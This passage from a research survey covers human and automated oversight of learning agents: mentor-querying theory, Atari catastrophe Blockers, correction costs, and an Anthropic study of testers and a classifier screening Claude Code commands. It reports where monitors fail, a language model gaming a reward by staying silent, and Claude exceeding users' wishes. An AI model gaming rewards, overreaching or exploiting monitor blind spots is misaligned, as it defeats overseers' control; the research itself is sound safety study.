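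If the risk is the same at every step, the constant-hazard model applies again. In that model, a 0.1 per cent risk per step left a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires a risk of only about 0.001 per cent per step. A no-regret learner isn't safe enough here, because its total losses can keep growing while the average shrinks, so the total regret has to approach zero.

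The agent never sees the probabilities, since in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns by asking the expert, whom Plaut and colleagues call a mentor, and seeing what the expert does. To use an answer more than once, it has to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this possible *local generalization*. If x and x′ are two situations, then using the expert's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

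L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. They give the example of spots on an X-ray. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot is probably almost as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two spots aren't really similar, and the measure of distance should reflect that.

### Why too few questions can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks the expert shrinks to zero as runs get longer. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe that the expert would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the upcoming situations in advance.

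The proof divides the possible situations into sections, so that knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help in any other. Suppose a run has a million steps, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk of causing catastrophe rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle and averages 1 in 40,000.

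If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of being fatal, but with so many of them, the agent's chance of surviving the run is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

Asking one question in each of the ten thousand sections would have made this agent safe, and would have taken only 1 per cent of the steps. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the number of sections grow with the length of the run. For any rule that asks less and less often, some number of sections is too large for the questions to cover but small enough for the wrong guesses to add up. Dividing the world further eventually makes the mistakes harmless. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least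 a 61 per cent chance of surviving the million steps.

In a world with a fixed number of sections, an agent could eventually ask about all of them. The impossibility result therefore applies when nobody can limit in advance how often the right action changes from one situation to the next.

### When the agent can become self-sufficient

Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how complicated the expert's policy can be. They measure this with the *VC dimension*, which for two actions is the largest number of situations in which the candidate policies can produce every possible combination of actions. If a driver brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance, the candidate policies differ only in that distance, and the VC dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 independent sections, it is 10,000.

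The guarantee requires a finite VC dimension and situations that aren't too concentrated in one small region. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, it requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite. The algorithm combines two kinds of question:

- It occasionally asks at random, and reduces the weight of any candidate policy that disagrees with the answer. The weighted policies propose the agent's next action.
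- It looks for an earlier question where the expert took the proposed action in a similar situation. If the nearest one is too far away, the agent asks again and does what the expert says.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can raise the risk of catastrophe. If L is 1, the distance limit is 0.001 and the agent makes 20 mistakes, the mistakes add at most about 2 percentage points to that risk.

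In Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues' later version, when one feature describes each situation, the distance limit shrinks as T^(−1/2) and the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/4). The added risk therefore falls roughly as T^(−1/4), while the number of questions grows as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a run of 10,000 steps has an added risk of 10 per cent and requires 1,000 questions. A run of 100 million steps has an added risk of 1 per cent and requires a million questions. The agent asks at a tenth of the rate in the longer run, but the expert has to answer a thousand times as many questions.

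### A steady stream of new situations

The agent can skip a question only when a situation resembles an earlier one. Suppose n features describe each situation, each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent divides each range into ten equal parts, producing 10^n boxes. The agent asks once in each box it enters and reuses the answer after that. The third column of the table shows how many questions it asks in a million random situations. The last column uses the bound from Plaut and colleagues, again without constants, to show how long a run must be before the agent asks in only a tenth of the steps.

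| Features (n) | Boxes | Questions in a million steps | Run length for a 10 per cent asking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10^4 steps |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10^6 steps |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10^8 steps |
| 6 | 1 million | 632,000 | 10^14 steps |
| 8 | 100 million | 995,000 | 10^18 steps |

With three features, the agent soon rarely queries the expert, but with eight it still does so at nearly every step because almost every situation falls in a new box. A car making ten decisions a second would take about 3 billion years to complete 10^18 steps.

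New territory has the same effect even with a single feature. On an endless road where every kilometre needs its own answer, the number of questions grows in proportion to the distance driven. Plaut and colleagues' bound includes the size of the region the agent has visited, raised to the power n, so it guarantees fewer questions per step only if that region doesn't grow too fast.

Real sensors provide many more than eight numbers. ALVINN's images had 960 pixels, although a few features might be enough to describe the road well. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need to identify those features, but it needs a perfect measure of how far the current situation is from earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. They also expect that an initial set of demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions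 the agent asks, since the expert would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering them.

### Actions with lasting effects

Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider only catastrophic mistakes, and they assume that the agent and the expert face the same sequence of situations. In most tasks, however, the agent's actions affect what happens next, and it has to get something done as well as stay safe. The three researchers left open whether an agent could handle such tasks in a single run while asking the expert for help less and less often.

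Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues showed that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare separate runs by the agent and the expert from the same starting point. If the expert goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent loses a point at almost every step from then on.

Their proof splits the loss into the part from being in worse states and the part from choosing worse actions in those states. An irreversible slip can lose at most the whole run's reward. Therefore, if an algorithm limits the total added risk of a slip to ρ in every problem of the earlier kind, the expected loss is at most (T + 1)ρ. With 10,000 steps and a ρ of 0.001, that is about 10 points out of 10,000. The average loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer, because ρ does. The questions also become rarer, at the rates in the table.

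An agent that pursues rewards can also do better than its expert. The 2026 paper *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* describes an agent that chooses its own actions until it estimates that even its best plan has a value of −1 or less. A mentor policy then takes over. The agent never observes negative rewards, so it should become more confident over time and hand over control less often. Over T steps, it does about as well as its best mentor, or better, except from slightly more than T^(2/3) starting points. For a million steps, that is roughly 10,000 exceptions.

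Sometimes nobody is available to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent do nothing, which is always safe and earns zero. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. It knows only that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation and that the reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

The algorithm acts only in a region around the familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region that turn out to be harmful. Its average loss per step approaches zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution. No algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar. The agent then has to either take a serious risk to find out whether acting is worthwhile, or do nothing, which teaches it nothing and gives up whatever it could have earned. Doing nothing may not be safe either, since a car can't safely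 stop in the middle of a motorway.

### What carries over to real agents

Both kinds of asking agent, like Sekhari and colleagues' gate, can miss a mistake that all their plausible models share, because their guarantees assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no model will match a real person exactly. They suggest that the imitator might still be safe if the best available model rarely causes bad events, but they don't prove it.

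The computation is also far from feasible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm keeps a list of up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the accuracy of the list. With d at 10 and ε at 0.001, the list can hold about 10^46 policies, each of which needs a weight. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The conservative imitator has a similar problem. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) call the imitator intractable in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* and know of no good way to approximate it. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

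An experiment by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues shows why developers might still want a conservative imitator. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. To keep it close to ordinary conversation, they limited how far its behaviour could depart from that of the original model, which had learned by imitation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score. The limit allowed this because the original model gave silence a low probability, but not zero. A conservative imitator would rule out any action to which even one plausible model gives zero probability. The researchers couldn't test this, because nobody has built such an imitator for a language model.

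They also give a reason to expect new situations to keep arriving. In their mathematical setting, an agent never runs out of simple events that it hasn't seen before, however long its history. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite having enormous amounts of data. An agent may be able to ask for help less often over time, since one answer may cover many new events, but a long record of good performance doesn't show that it can stop asking.

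The theories also rest on different assumptions about the person answering. Plaut and colleagues assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow the expert to act at random and change over time, as long as one of the models describes the changes. If two people with different habits share the job, that model has to account for both people's habits and their shifts. Under either theory, the agent is only as safe as the expert, whose answers could also be wrong.

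The person also has to be available immediately. With DAgger, someone can label a recording the next day, but these agents need the answer before they act. For the lane-keeping car, that means within a tenth of a second, unless it has a safe way to wait. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano raised a related concern that if something unfamiliar happens to many agents at once, they may all stop and ask.

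## How much human time do corrections take, and why can it rise as the agent improves?

An overseer who has to be ready to correct an agent at every step spends most of the time watching it do nothing wrong. The total time depends on how long each observation takes, how often the agent errs and how many errors the overseer has to see. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) quantified all of these in an experiment with Atari games.

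### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

The agents in this experiment learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and collecting rewards instead of copying an expert. Imitation came in through a safety check:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person sees it together with the current screen. The game runs slowly enough for the person to keep up.
2. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty.
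3. The program records every screen and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers train a network, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Two of the researchers watched the agent play. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic. A person could prevent each of these outcomes at the last moment without being good at the game.

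| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves too close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | One in 10,000 frames, down from one in 200 |

Without any oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

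Road Runner was harder because losing a life at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker worked well for about 16 million frames of training. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote, and the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labelled. After retraining, the average death rate was 20 times lower.

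Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but never blocked kept causing them in all three games. The Pong agent kept forgetting what it had learned, and even after it mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, although the person doesn't have to keep supervising. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so a few hours of human time could protect many agents.

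### Why rarer errors make corrections dearer

Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data. For Pong, this gives

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds,

or a little over four hours. Each useful example took about two minutes of watching.

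The time was this short because a new agent errs often. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds,

or about 110 days of watching around the clock. In eight-hour shifts, that is 333 days. The agent errs 600 times less often, so each useful example takes 600 times as long to find, or about 22 hours. Working faster helps only a little. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum for a human at 0.1 seconds per observation, which would still mean two weeks without a break.

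The same thing happens with the lane-keeping car. An overseer riding along makes a correction every 100 seconds if the car errs once in 1,000 steps, but only every 2.8 hours if it errs once in 100,000. With 60 corrected steps per takeover, and counting the time spent watching, the cost ratio c rises from about 17 to about 1,700. The overseer could have used those 2.8 hours to record 100,000 steps of their own driving.

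As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, so a person must watch longer to collect the same number of corrections. An hour of watching costs the same however good the agent is, and a better agent does less harm, but each further improvement takes more hours. Suppose 120 corrections always halve the error rate. Starting from one error in 166 observations, the first halving takes 4.4 hours and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth takes about 2,270 hours, slightly more than the first nine together. Real agents may learn faster or slower, but the wait between errors still doubles each time the error rate halves.

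Errors can also be rare because the agent takes a long time to reach the places where they happen. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues considered treating falls from ledges as catastrophes. They estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds a frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years without a break.

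### Finding errors without watching everything

These totals assume that a person finds errors only by watching the agent act. Developers can instead provoke errors where they do no harm. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively or that have been trained in a simulator to find catastrophes. If such an agent attempted a catastrophe in one of every 166 observations, the human time required would return to about four hours. However, the provoked errors might differ from those a capable agent makes later. For example, the Road Runner agent learned its trick with the corner only after millions of frames.

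A single error can also yield several corrections. For *FailPoint-X* (2026), a person marked the part of a robot's failed run where the failure began, usually 10 to 40 frames. The procedure then randomly picked ten of those frames as starting points for takeovers. One failure could therefore supply ten recoveries, cutting the waiting time for each by a factor of ten. The operator succeeded in 88.8 per cent of attempts, so even someone who knew a failure was coming could not always prevent it.

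Another option is to use a learned model of the environment to predict errors. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) builds on the Atari method. Before the agent acts, a program predicts the next several steps and checks them with networks that imitate a human overseer. If a catastrophe looks likely, a planning program chooses a different action. This can catch dangers that a person could not prevent at the last moment. In simulated control tasks, it led to fewer catastrophes than the original method. It still needs enough human judgements to train the networks, and it can miss a danger if its predictions are wrong.

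A gate can also flag suspicious observations for the person to check. Suppose it flags 1 per cent of them and catches 90 per cent of the errors. With one error in 100,000 observations, the person looks at about 1,100 for each error found, and collecting 120 examples of errors takes 30 hours instead of 2,700. The other 10 per cent of errors go through unseen. Saunders and colleagues therefore require a gate that misses no new kind of catastrophe. If the task can wait, the gate can hold a suspicious action until someone can judge it.

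### Labelling actions after the fact

In Pong, the person mostly had to decide whether an action was acceptable, which took 0.8 seconds on average. Saying what the agent should have done is harder, particularly for someone who isn't controlling it.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then taught one version of the robot with 40 more demonstrations, and another by labelling 40 of the robot's own runs, as in DAgger. To label a run, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved, so labelling took at least twice as long as the run itself.

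Robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for those trained partly on labelled runs. Five of the students later demonstrated the task again and tried to reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. The correlation between their labels and their real movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. A correlation of 1 means the two always varied together.

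Poor labels may not explain the whole difference, because the robot's own runs also led it into awkward positions that needed complicated corrections. But DAgger did as well as cloning in the researchers' simulated grid worlds, where a program gave perfect labels and the learner could represent the program's policy. When random mistakes were added to the labels, both methods needed more data but still performed similarly. People's mistakes may do more damage than random ones if they follow a pattern, such as always underestimating how far to push.

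### The time and disruption of a takeover

Handing control to a person takes care, especially with a complicated robot. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which deals with robot hands, the system stores the last five seconds of the robot's movements so that an operator who expects a failure can pick a point to go back to. The operator then matches their hand position to the robot's on a screen, and the system shifts control to them gradually over two seconds. That two-second shift alone would take 20 steps in the lane-keeping car.

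When a person takes over completely, the robot's command can jump suddenly from the policy's to the person's, and it can jump again when they let go. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead mixed the two commands throughout the correction. The person got more control when they pushed harder, when their command differed from the policy's or when the robot was in an unfamiliar state. This made the changes of control 57 per cent smoother than with full takeovers using HG-DAgger's method.

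Robots trained on the smoother data also performed better. Two of the researchers gave corrections over five rounds on two real tasks. After training on corrections made with blended control, the robot scooped almonds into a bag in 50 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent after training on full takeovers. It put a can in a cupboard in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but blending also did better in two of three simulated tasks. Blending shortened data collection by 6 per cent, so most of the benefit came from better corrections rather than faster ones.

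Smith and colleagues asked 14 people with little experience of robots to give corrections. Blending helped them finish the tasks faster and intervene for fewer steps, though they didn't find the work any easier. With full takeovers, their corrections reduced the almond-scooping robot's success rate to zero. Time novices spend on corrections can therefore make a robot worse, which a count of hours or takeovers doesn't show.

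The timing of a takeover also affects the robot's later success. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) found this in a drawer-opening task by having an expert take over at six different points and training a robot on the same amount of expert data from each.

People often wait to see how an agent does before they step in. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots for about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of which were corrections. Just before a takeover, the robots' latest actions were about as good as at other times, but their progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. A person has to follow the robot for a while to judge its progress, so showing them isolated moments may not work as well.

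The corrections were also worse on average than demonstrations of the same tasks. By the end of training, the robots' policies selected different actions from the humans', and Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that these were at least as good. They suggest that the robot and the person had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Copying the person exactly would then interfere with a method that already works. Their algorithm uses a correction as a suggestion of what to try, and learns from the task's rewards whether the suggestion was good.

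### Return on human effort in a fleet

Watching costs less per robot if one person can look after several. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied fleets of robots that share one policy and a small group of supervisors. They measure the *return on human effort*, which is roughly

(M/N) × total reward / human time spent helping,

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. Helping includes controlling a robot and resetting one that has got stuck.

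Hoque and colleagues' method sends people first to robots that have failed and can't continue, then to those that are uncertain what to do, and then to those at risk of failing. Early in training, though, it leaves failed robots where they are so that supervisors can teach the others. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors that were themselves programs, the method achieved a return up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. With two real people and four robot arms, the advantage was small. The researchers think one reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the robot uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

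The measure leaves out the time supervisors spend waiting. Ten people on duty for 10,000 steps supply 100,000 steps of human time. Suppose they spend 20,000 of these helping, and the robots later improve until they need only 10,000 for the same reward. The return doubles, but all ten people are still on duty. The improvement saves human time only if some of them can leave, look after more robots or do something else, as participants in ThriftyDAgger's user study did when they played a card game. The calculation also assumes that a person understands each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly.

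Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained robots for another 10,000 steps in which people could reset them but not teach them. One set had learned only from demonstrations, including extra ones that took as much human time as the help given to the other set.

| Simulated task | Training | Successes | Resets by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Demonstrations only | 0 | 11,925 |
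| Humanoid walking | Help from supervisors | 771 | 289 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | Demonstrations only | 70 | 523 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | Help from supervisors | 6,033 | 2,344 |

For the same amount of human time, help during training produced far better robots on both tasks. It also nearly eliminated resets for the walking robots. For the robot hands, resets more than quadrupled, but resets per success fell from 7.5 to 0.4. A better agent can therefore take more human time in total because it completes more tasks, even though each completed task takes much less.

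### Corrections and demonstrations in recent robots

Zheng and colleagues recorded 6.4 minutes of human time per demonstration and less than a minute per trajectory gathered under supervision. Much of that saving came from supervising four robots at once. With one person per robot, the supervised trajectories would have taken 24 to 34 person-hours, depending on the method and the robot model, which is about half the time needed for the same number of demonstrations. The software also collected data in simulation for five hours with nobody present.

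*AutoIntervene* (2026) compared corrections with extra demonstrations on seven robot tasks. Its system returns control to the robot once the robot is back in a familiar state and its proposed action looks normal. Robots trained on these corrections had a higher average success rate than robots trained on more full demonstrations, with about 74 per cent less additional recorded time. They also did better than robots trained on corrections where a person decided when to switch, because people tended to keep control after the problem was over. The recorded time doesn't include time spent watching the robot, so the saving in human hours could be smaller.

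In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a large robot model on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. The company counted episodes instead of hours, so the last column of the table shows how long the episodes with corrections would have taken if each had lasted the full time limit used in the tests.

| Task | Episodes with corrections | Episodes without | Time limit | Hours with corrections |
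|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding varied laundry | 287 | 450 | 500 seconds | 40 |
| Making espresso | 429 | 414 | 200 seconds | 24 |
| Assembling boxes, per round | 360 | 600 | 600 seconds | 60 |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, per round | 0 | 300 | 200 seconds | 0 |

An expert had to monitor each correction episode but controlled the robot for only part of it, so the time in control was shorter than these figures. For box assembly, the main text describes the 600 other episodes as the robot's own attempts, while an appendix calls them demonstrations. For varied laundry and espresso, adding this data to the initial demonstrations more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failures, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from the corrections.

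The company's researchers describe intervening as "a disruptive event" and use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. They say even expert operators can't correct at a consistent quality or improve subtle things such as the robot's overall speed. With T-shirts and shorts, the robot worked almost as fast as the person who had recorded the demonstrations and became hard to correct. For that task, the researchers trained it further on its own attempts alone.

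When robots learn from their own attempts, people still have to judge whether each attempt succeeded and prepare the next one. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots learned this way after an initial phase of demonstrations and corrections. When a robot failed, the program searched successful runs for similar moments and trained the shared policy on the robots' actions at those moments. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent without further human control. But operators labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the workspace, and that work grows with the number of attempts, even if few fail.

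## Can an overseer correct an agent in situations new to both?

The guarantees for DAgger and STAGGER assume an expert who can give the right action in every state the agent reaches. But people are good at situations they have practised, and a drifting agent may reach situations they haven't. Sekhari and colleagues note that drivers can be confident on familiar roads, but call it a strong assumption that they would be equally confident in emergencies they have rarely faced.

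An overseer may miss the agent's mistake, or may notice it and not know what the agent should do instead. When the overseer misses a mistake, the agent gets no correction and learns nothing from the time the overseer spent watching. A wrong correction goes into the training data and can make the agent worse.

### How often people notice

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that the company used to justify replacing most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks risky ones.

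Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew it was an evaluation, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

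| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest to approve them.

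If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They stopped six, which is a small number but suggests that commands the classifier misses are also hard for people to spot. If these testers had checked everything the classifier allowed, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

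Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because users get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a harmful command in real work can look like a sensible next step.

Real users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most commands are safe. They may look more closely at a plan than at a command they see after reviewing many others, or they may find more in a plan to disagree with.

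Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The comparison with careful reviewers is less favourable to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports a test on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses examined, it had detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. The post describes switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The later study measured typical behaviour,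 so it provides little evidence of what an attentive expert could catch.

### What missed errors add to the bill

The formula for human time from the Atari experiment, t × ρ × N, assumes that the person catches every error they see. If they catch only a share d, the agent has to make N/d errors before the person has supplied N corrections. The human time becomes

C = t × ρ × N/d.

Suppose a person spends five seconds on each prompt and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The table uses the detection rates from the Claude Code study.

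| Share of dangerous commands caught (d) | Prompts per correction | Human time per correction | Dangerous commands approved per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1,000 | 1.4 hours | 0 |
| 17 per cent | 5,900 | 8.2 hours | 4.9 |
| 13.6 per cent | 7,400 | 10.2 hours | 6.4 |
| 5 per cent | 20,000 | 27.8 hours | 19 |

Reading more carefully can therefore save time, if it raises the detection rate by a larger factor than the time spent on each prompt. If a person caught everything by spending 30 seconds on each prompt, a correction would take 8.3 hours instead of 10.2, and no dangerous command would get through.

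A better agent may make this harder. If halving its error rate also makes the overseer half as likely to notice each error, the time per correction quadruples. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. The Claude Code study doesn't test this directly because every tester saw one planted command. Its results show the effect of a longer session but not of rarer errors.

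When an overseer notices a mistake late, the delay in taking over can also significantly degrade the trained policy, according to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). The overseer then has to keep intervening until some takeovers come early enough to show how to prevent the original mistake.

### When the overseer cannot recover either

Recoverability, μ, is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on, so it depends on the expert's skill as well as on the task. Suppose the lane-keeping car starts to slide on ice early in a drive worth 6,000 points. An instructor trained in skid control brings it back into its lane within three seconds and loses at most 30 points. A driver who has never skidded may end up in a ditch and lose nearly all 6,000.

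If the policy errs on 0.1 per cent of the states it reaches, the loss with the instructor is at most μHε, or 180 points. With the inexperienced driver, μ is close to H, so DAgger's guarantee weakens to that of cloning, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge it can. An interactive label is worth at most R/μ recorded steps, which is 200 with the instructor but about one with the inexperienced driver.

A weak overseer increases the loss from mistakes in only some states. The large losses come from mistakes made just before the car goes into the ditch, when the right action would have kept it where the driver could still handle it. Once the car is in the ditch, all actions are equally useless, so another mistake adds no further loss.

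An overseer can sometimes get an agent out of an unfamiliar situation without knowing how to handle it. In *RaC* (2025), a method for training robots on long tasks, the operator first steers the robot back to a familiar state. A person can often do this by lifting the arm away from the table. But an agent that has sent a client the wrong contract can't undo that, and in a truly new situation the overseer may not know how to get back to a familiar state.

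An expert who recovers well may still be of limited help to a learner that can't copy the recovery. For example, a driving instructor can feel the tyres slipping, while the policy sees only camera images. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it an open question whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty in such cases.

### Labels that are wrong

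More labels can make up for random mistakes, as they did in Laskey and colleagues' grid worlds, but the number needed grows as the person becomes less sure. In Sekhari and colleagues' bounds, that number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between how often the person picks the best action and how often they pick the next most common one. With two actions, the gap is 0.8 if the person picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. If they pick it 60 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.2, and the learner needs about 16 times as many labels.

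When the overseer is usually wrong about a situation, extra labels make the learner more likely to be wrong too. Suppose a learner takes the majority of 101 labels for the same situation. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each label has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance. A driver who has never skidded, for example, may give the same wrong label, braking hard, for every patch of ice.

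More labels therefore can't remove the loss from consistent mistakes. Suppose the overseer is always wrong in one of every 1,000 states that the car reaches, and each mistake loses up to 10 points. Even a perfect copy of the overseer can lose 60 points in 6,000 steps. With a million candidate policies, STAGGER's limit on the loss from imperfect copying is about 59 points after 14,000 labels, 6 after 140,000 and 0.6 after 1.4 million. The combined limit falls from 119 points to 66 and then to 61, but no number of labels brings it below 60.

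A similar loss can remain when the expert has no clear preference. Sekhari and colleagues' limit on regret includes H points for every such situation that would arise if the expert's preferred actions were followed. If one drive in 200 includes a moment when the driver can only guess, the limit allows an average loss of 30 points per drive, however long training lasts.

These guarantees measure regret against the overseer, so none of them ensures that the agent will be better than its overseer. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit by splitting DAgger's shortfall from the best possible policy into the expert's own shortfall and a term for imperfect imitation. Labels can reduce only the imitation term.

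A low error rate can also be misleading when every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues imagine a racing car that turns onto a muddy track instead of a paved road. The overseer marks one wrong action at the fork, then agrees with everything the car does on the track because those are the best actions available there. The car loses the race despite making almost no errors. They also construct a task in which a learner too simple to represent both branches can settle permanently on the wrong one, even with unlimited correct labels.

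### Overseers who are still learning

In a situation new to both, the overseer's early labels are likely to be the worst. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, studied experts who improve during training, such as a person getting used to a robot's controls. They compare the learner with the best policy it could have had if the final version of the expert had supplied every label. The extra online regret is at most

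4δ × (sum over rounds of the average distance between the label given and the final expert's label),

where δ is the greatest possible distance between two actions. If the distance shrinks as 1/i in round i, it averages 0.052 over 100 rounds and 0.0075 over 1,000, so the early mistakes matter less and less. If it stays at 0.1, the average never falls.

This is encouraging for an overseer who practises one task until they are good at it. But the theorem requires only that the labels settle, and an overseer who settles on a bad habit meets that condition too. If new kinds of situation keep coming up, the overseer may have to start learning again each time. Balakrishna and colleagues used a planning program as the improving expert in their experiments, so they didn't test how quickly people improve.

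A group of overseers may know more than a single overseer. Sekhari and colleagues extend their method to groups of experts with different strengths, such as chess players who know openings and others who know endgames. The group's combined advice has to be good wherever it matters, which is hard to ensure in a situation that nobody has met.

### Learning from the decision to step in

An overseer may be able to tell that an agent is making a mistake without being able to demonstrate the right action, just as a passenger can tell that a car is skidding without being able to stop it. If so, the agent could learn from the fact that the overseer stepped in and rely less on what the overseer did next.

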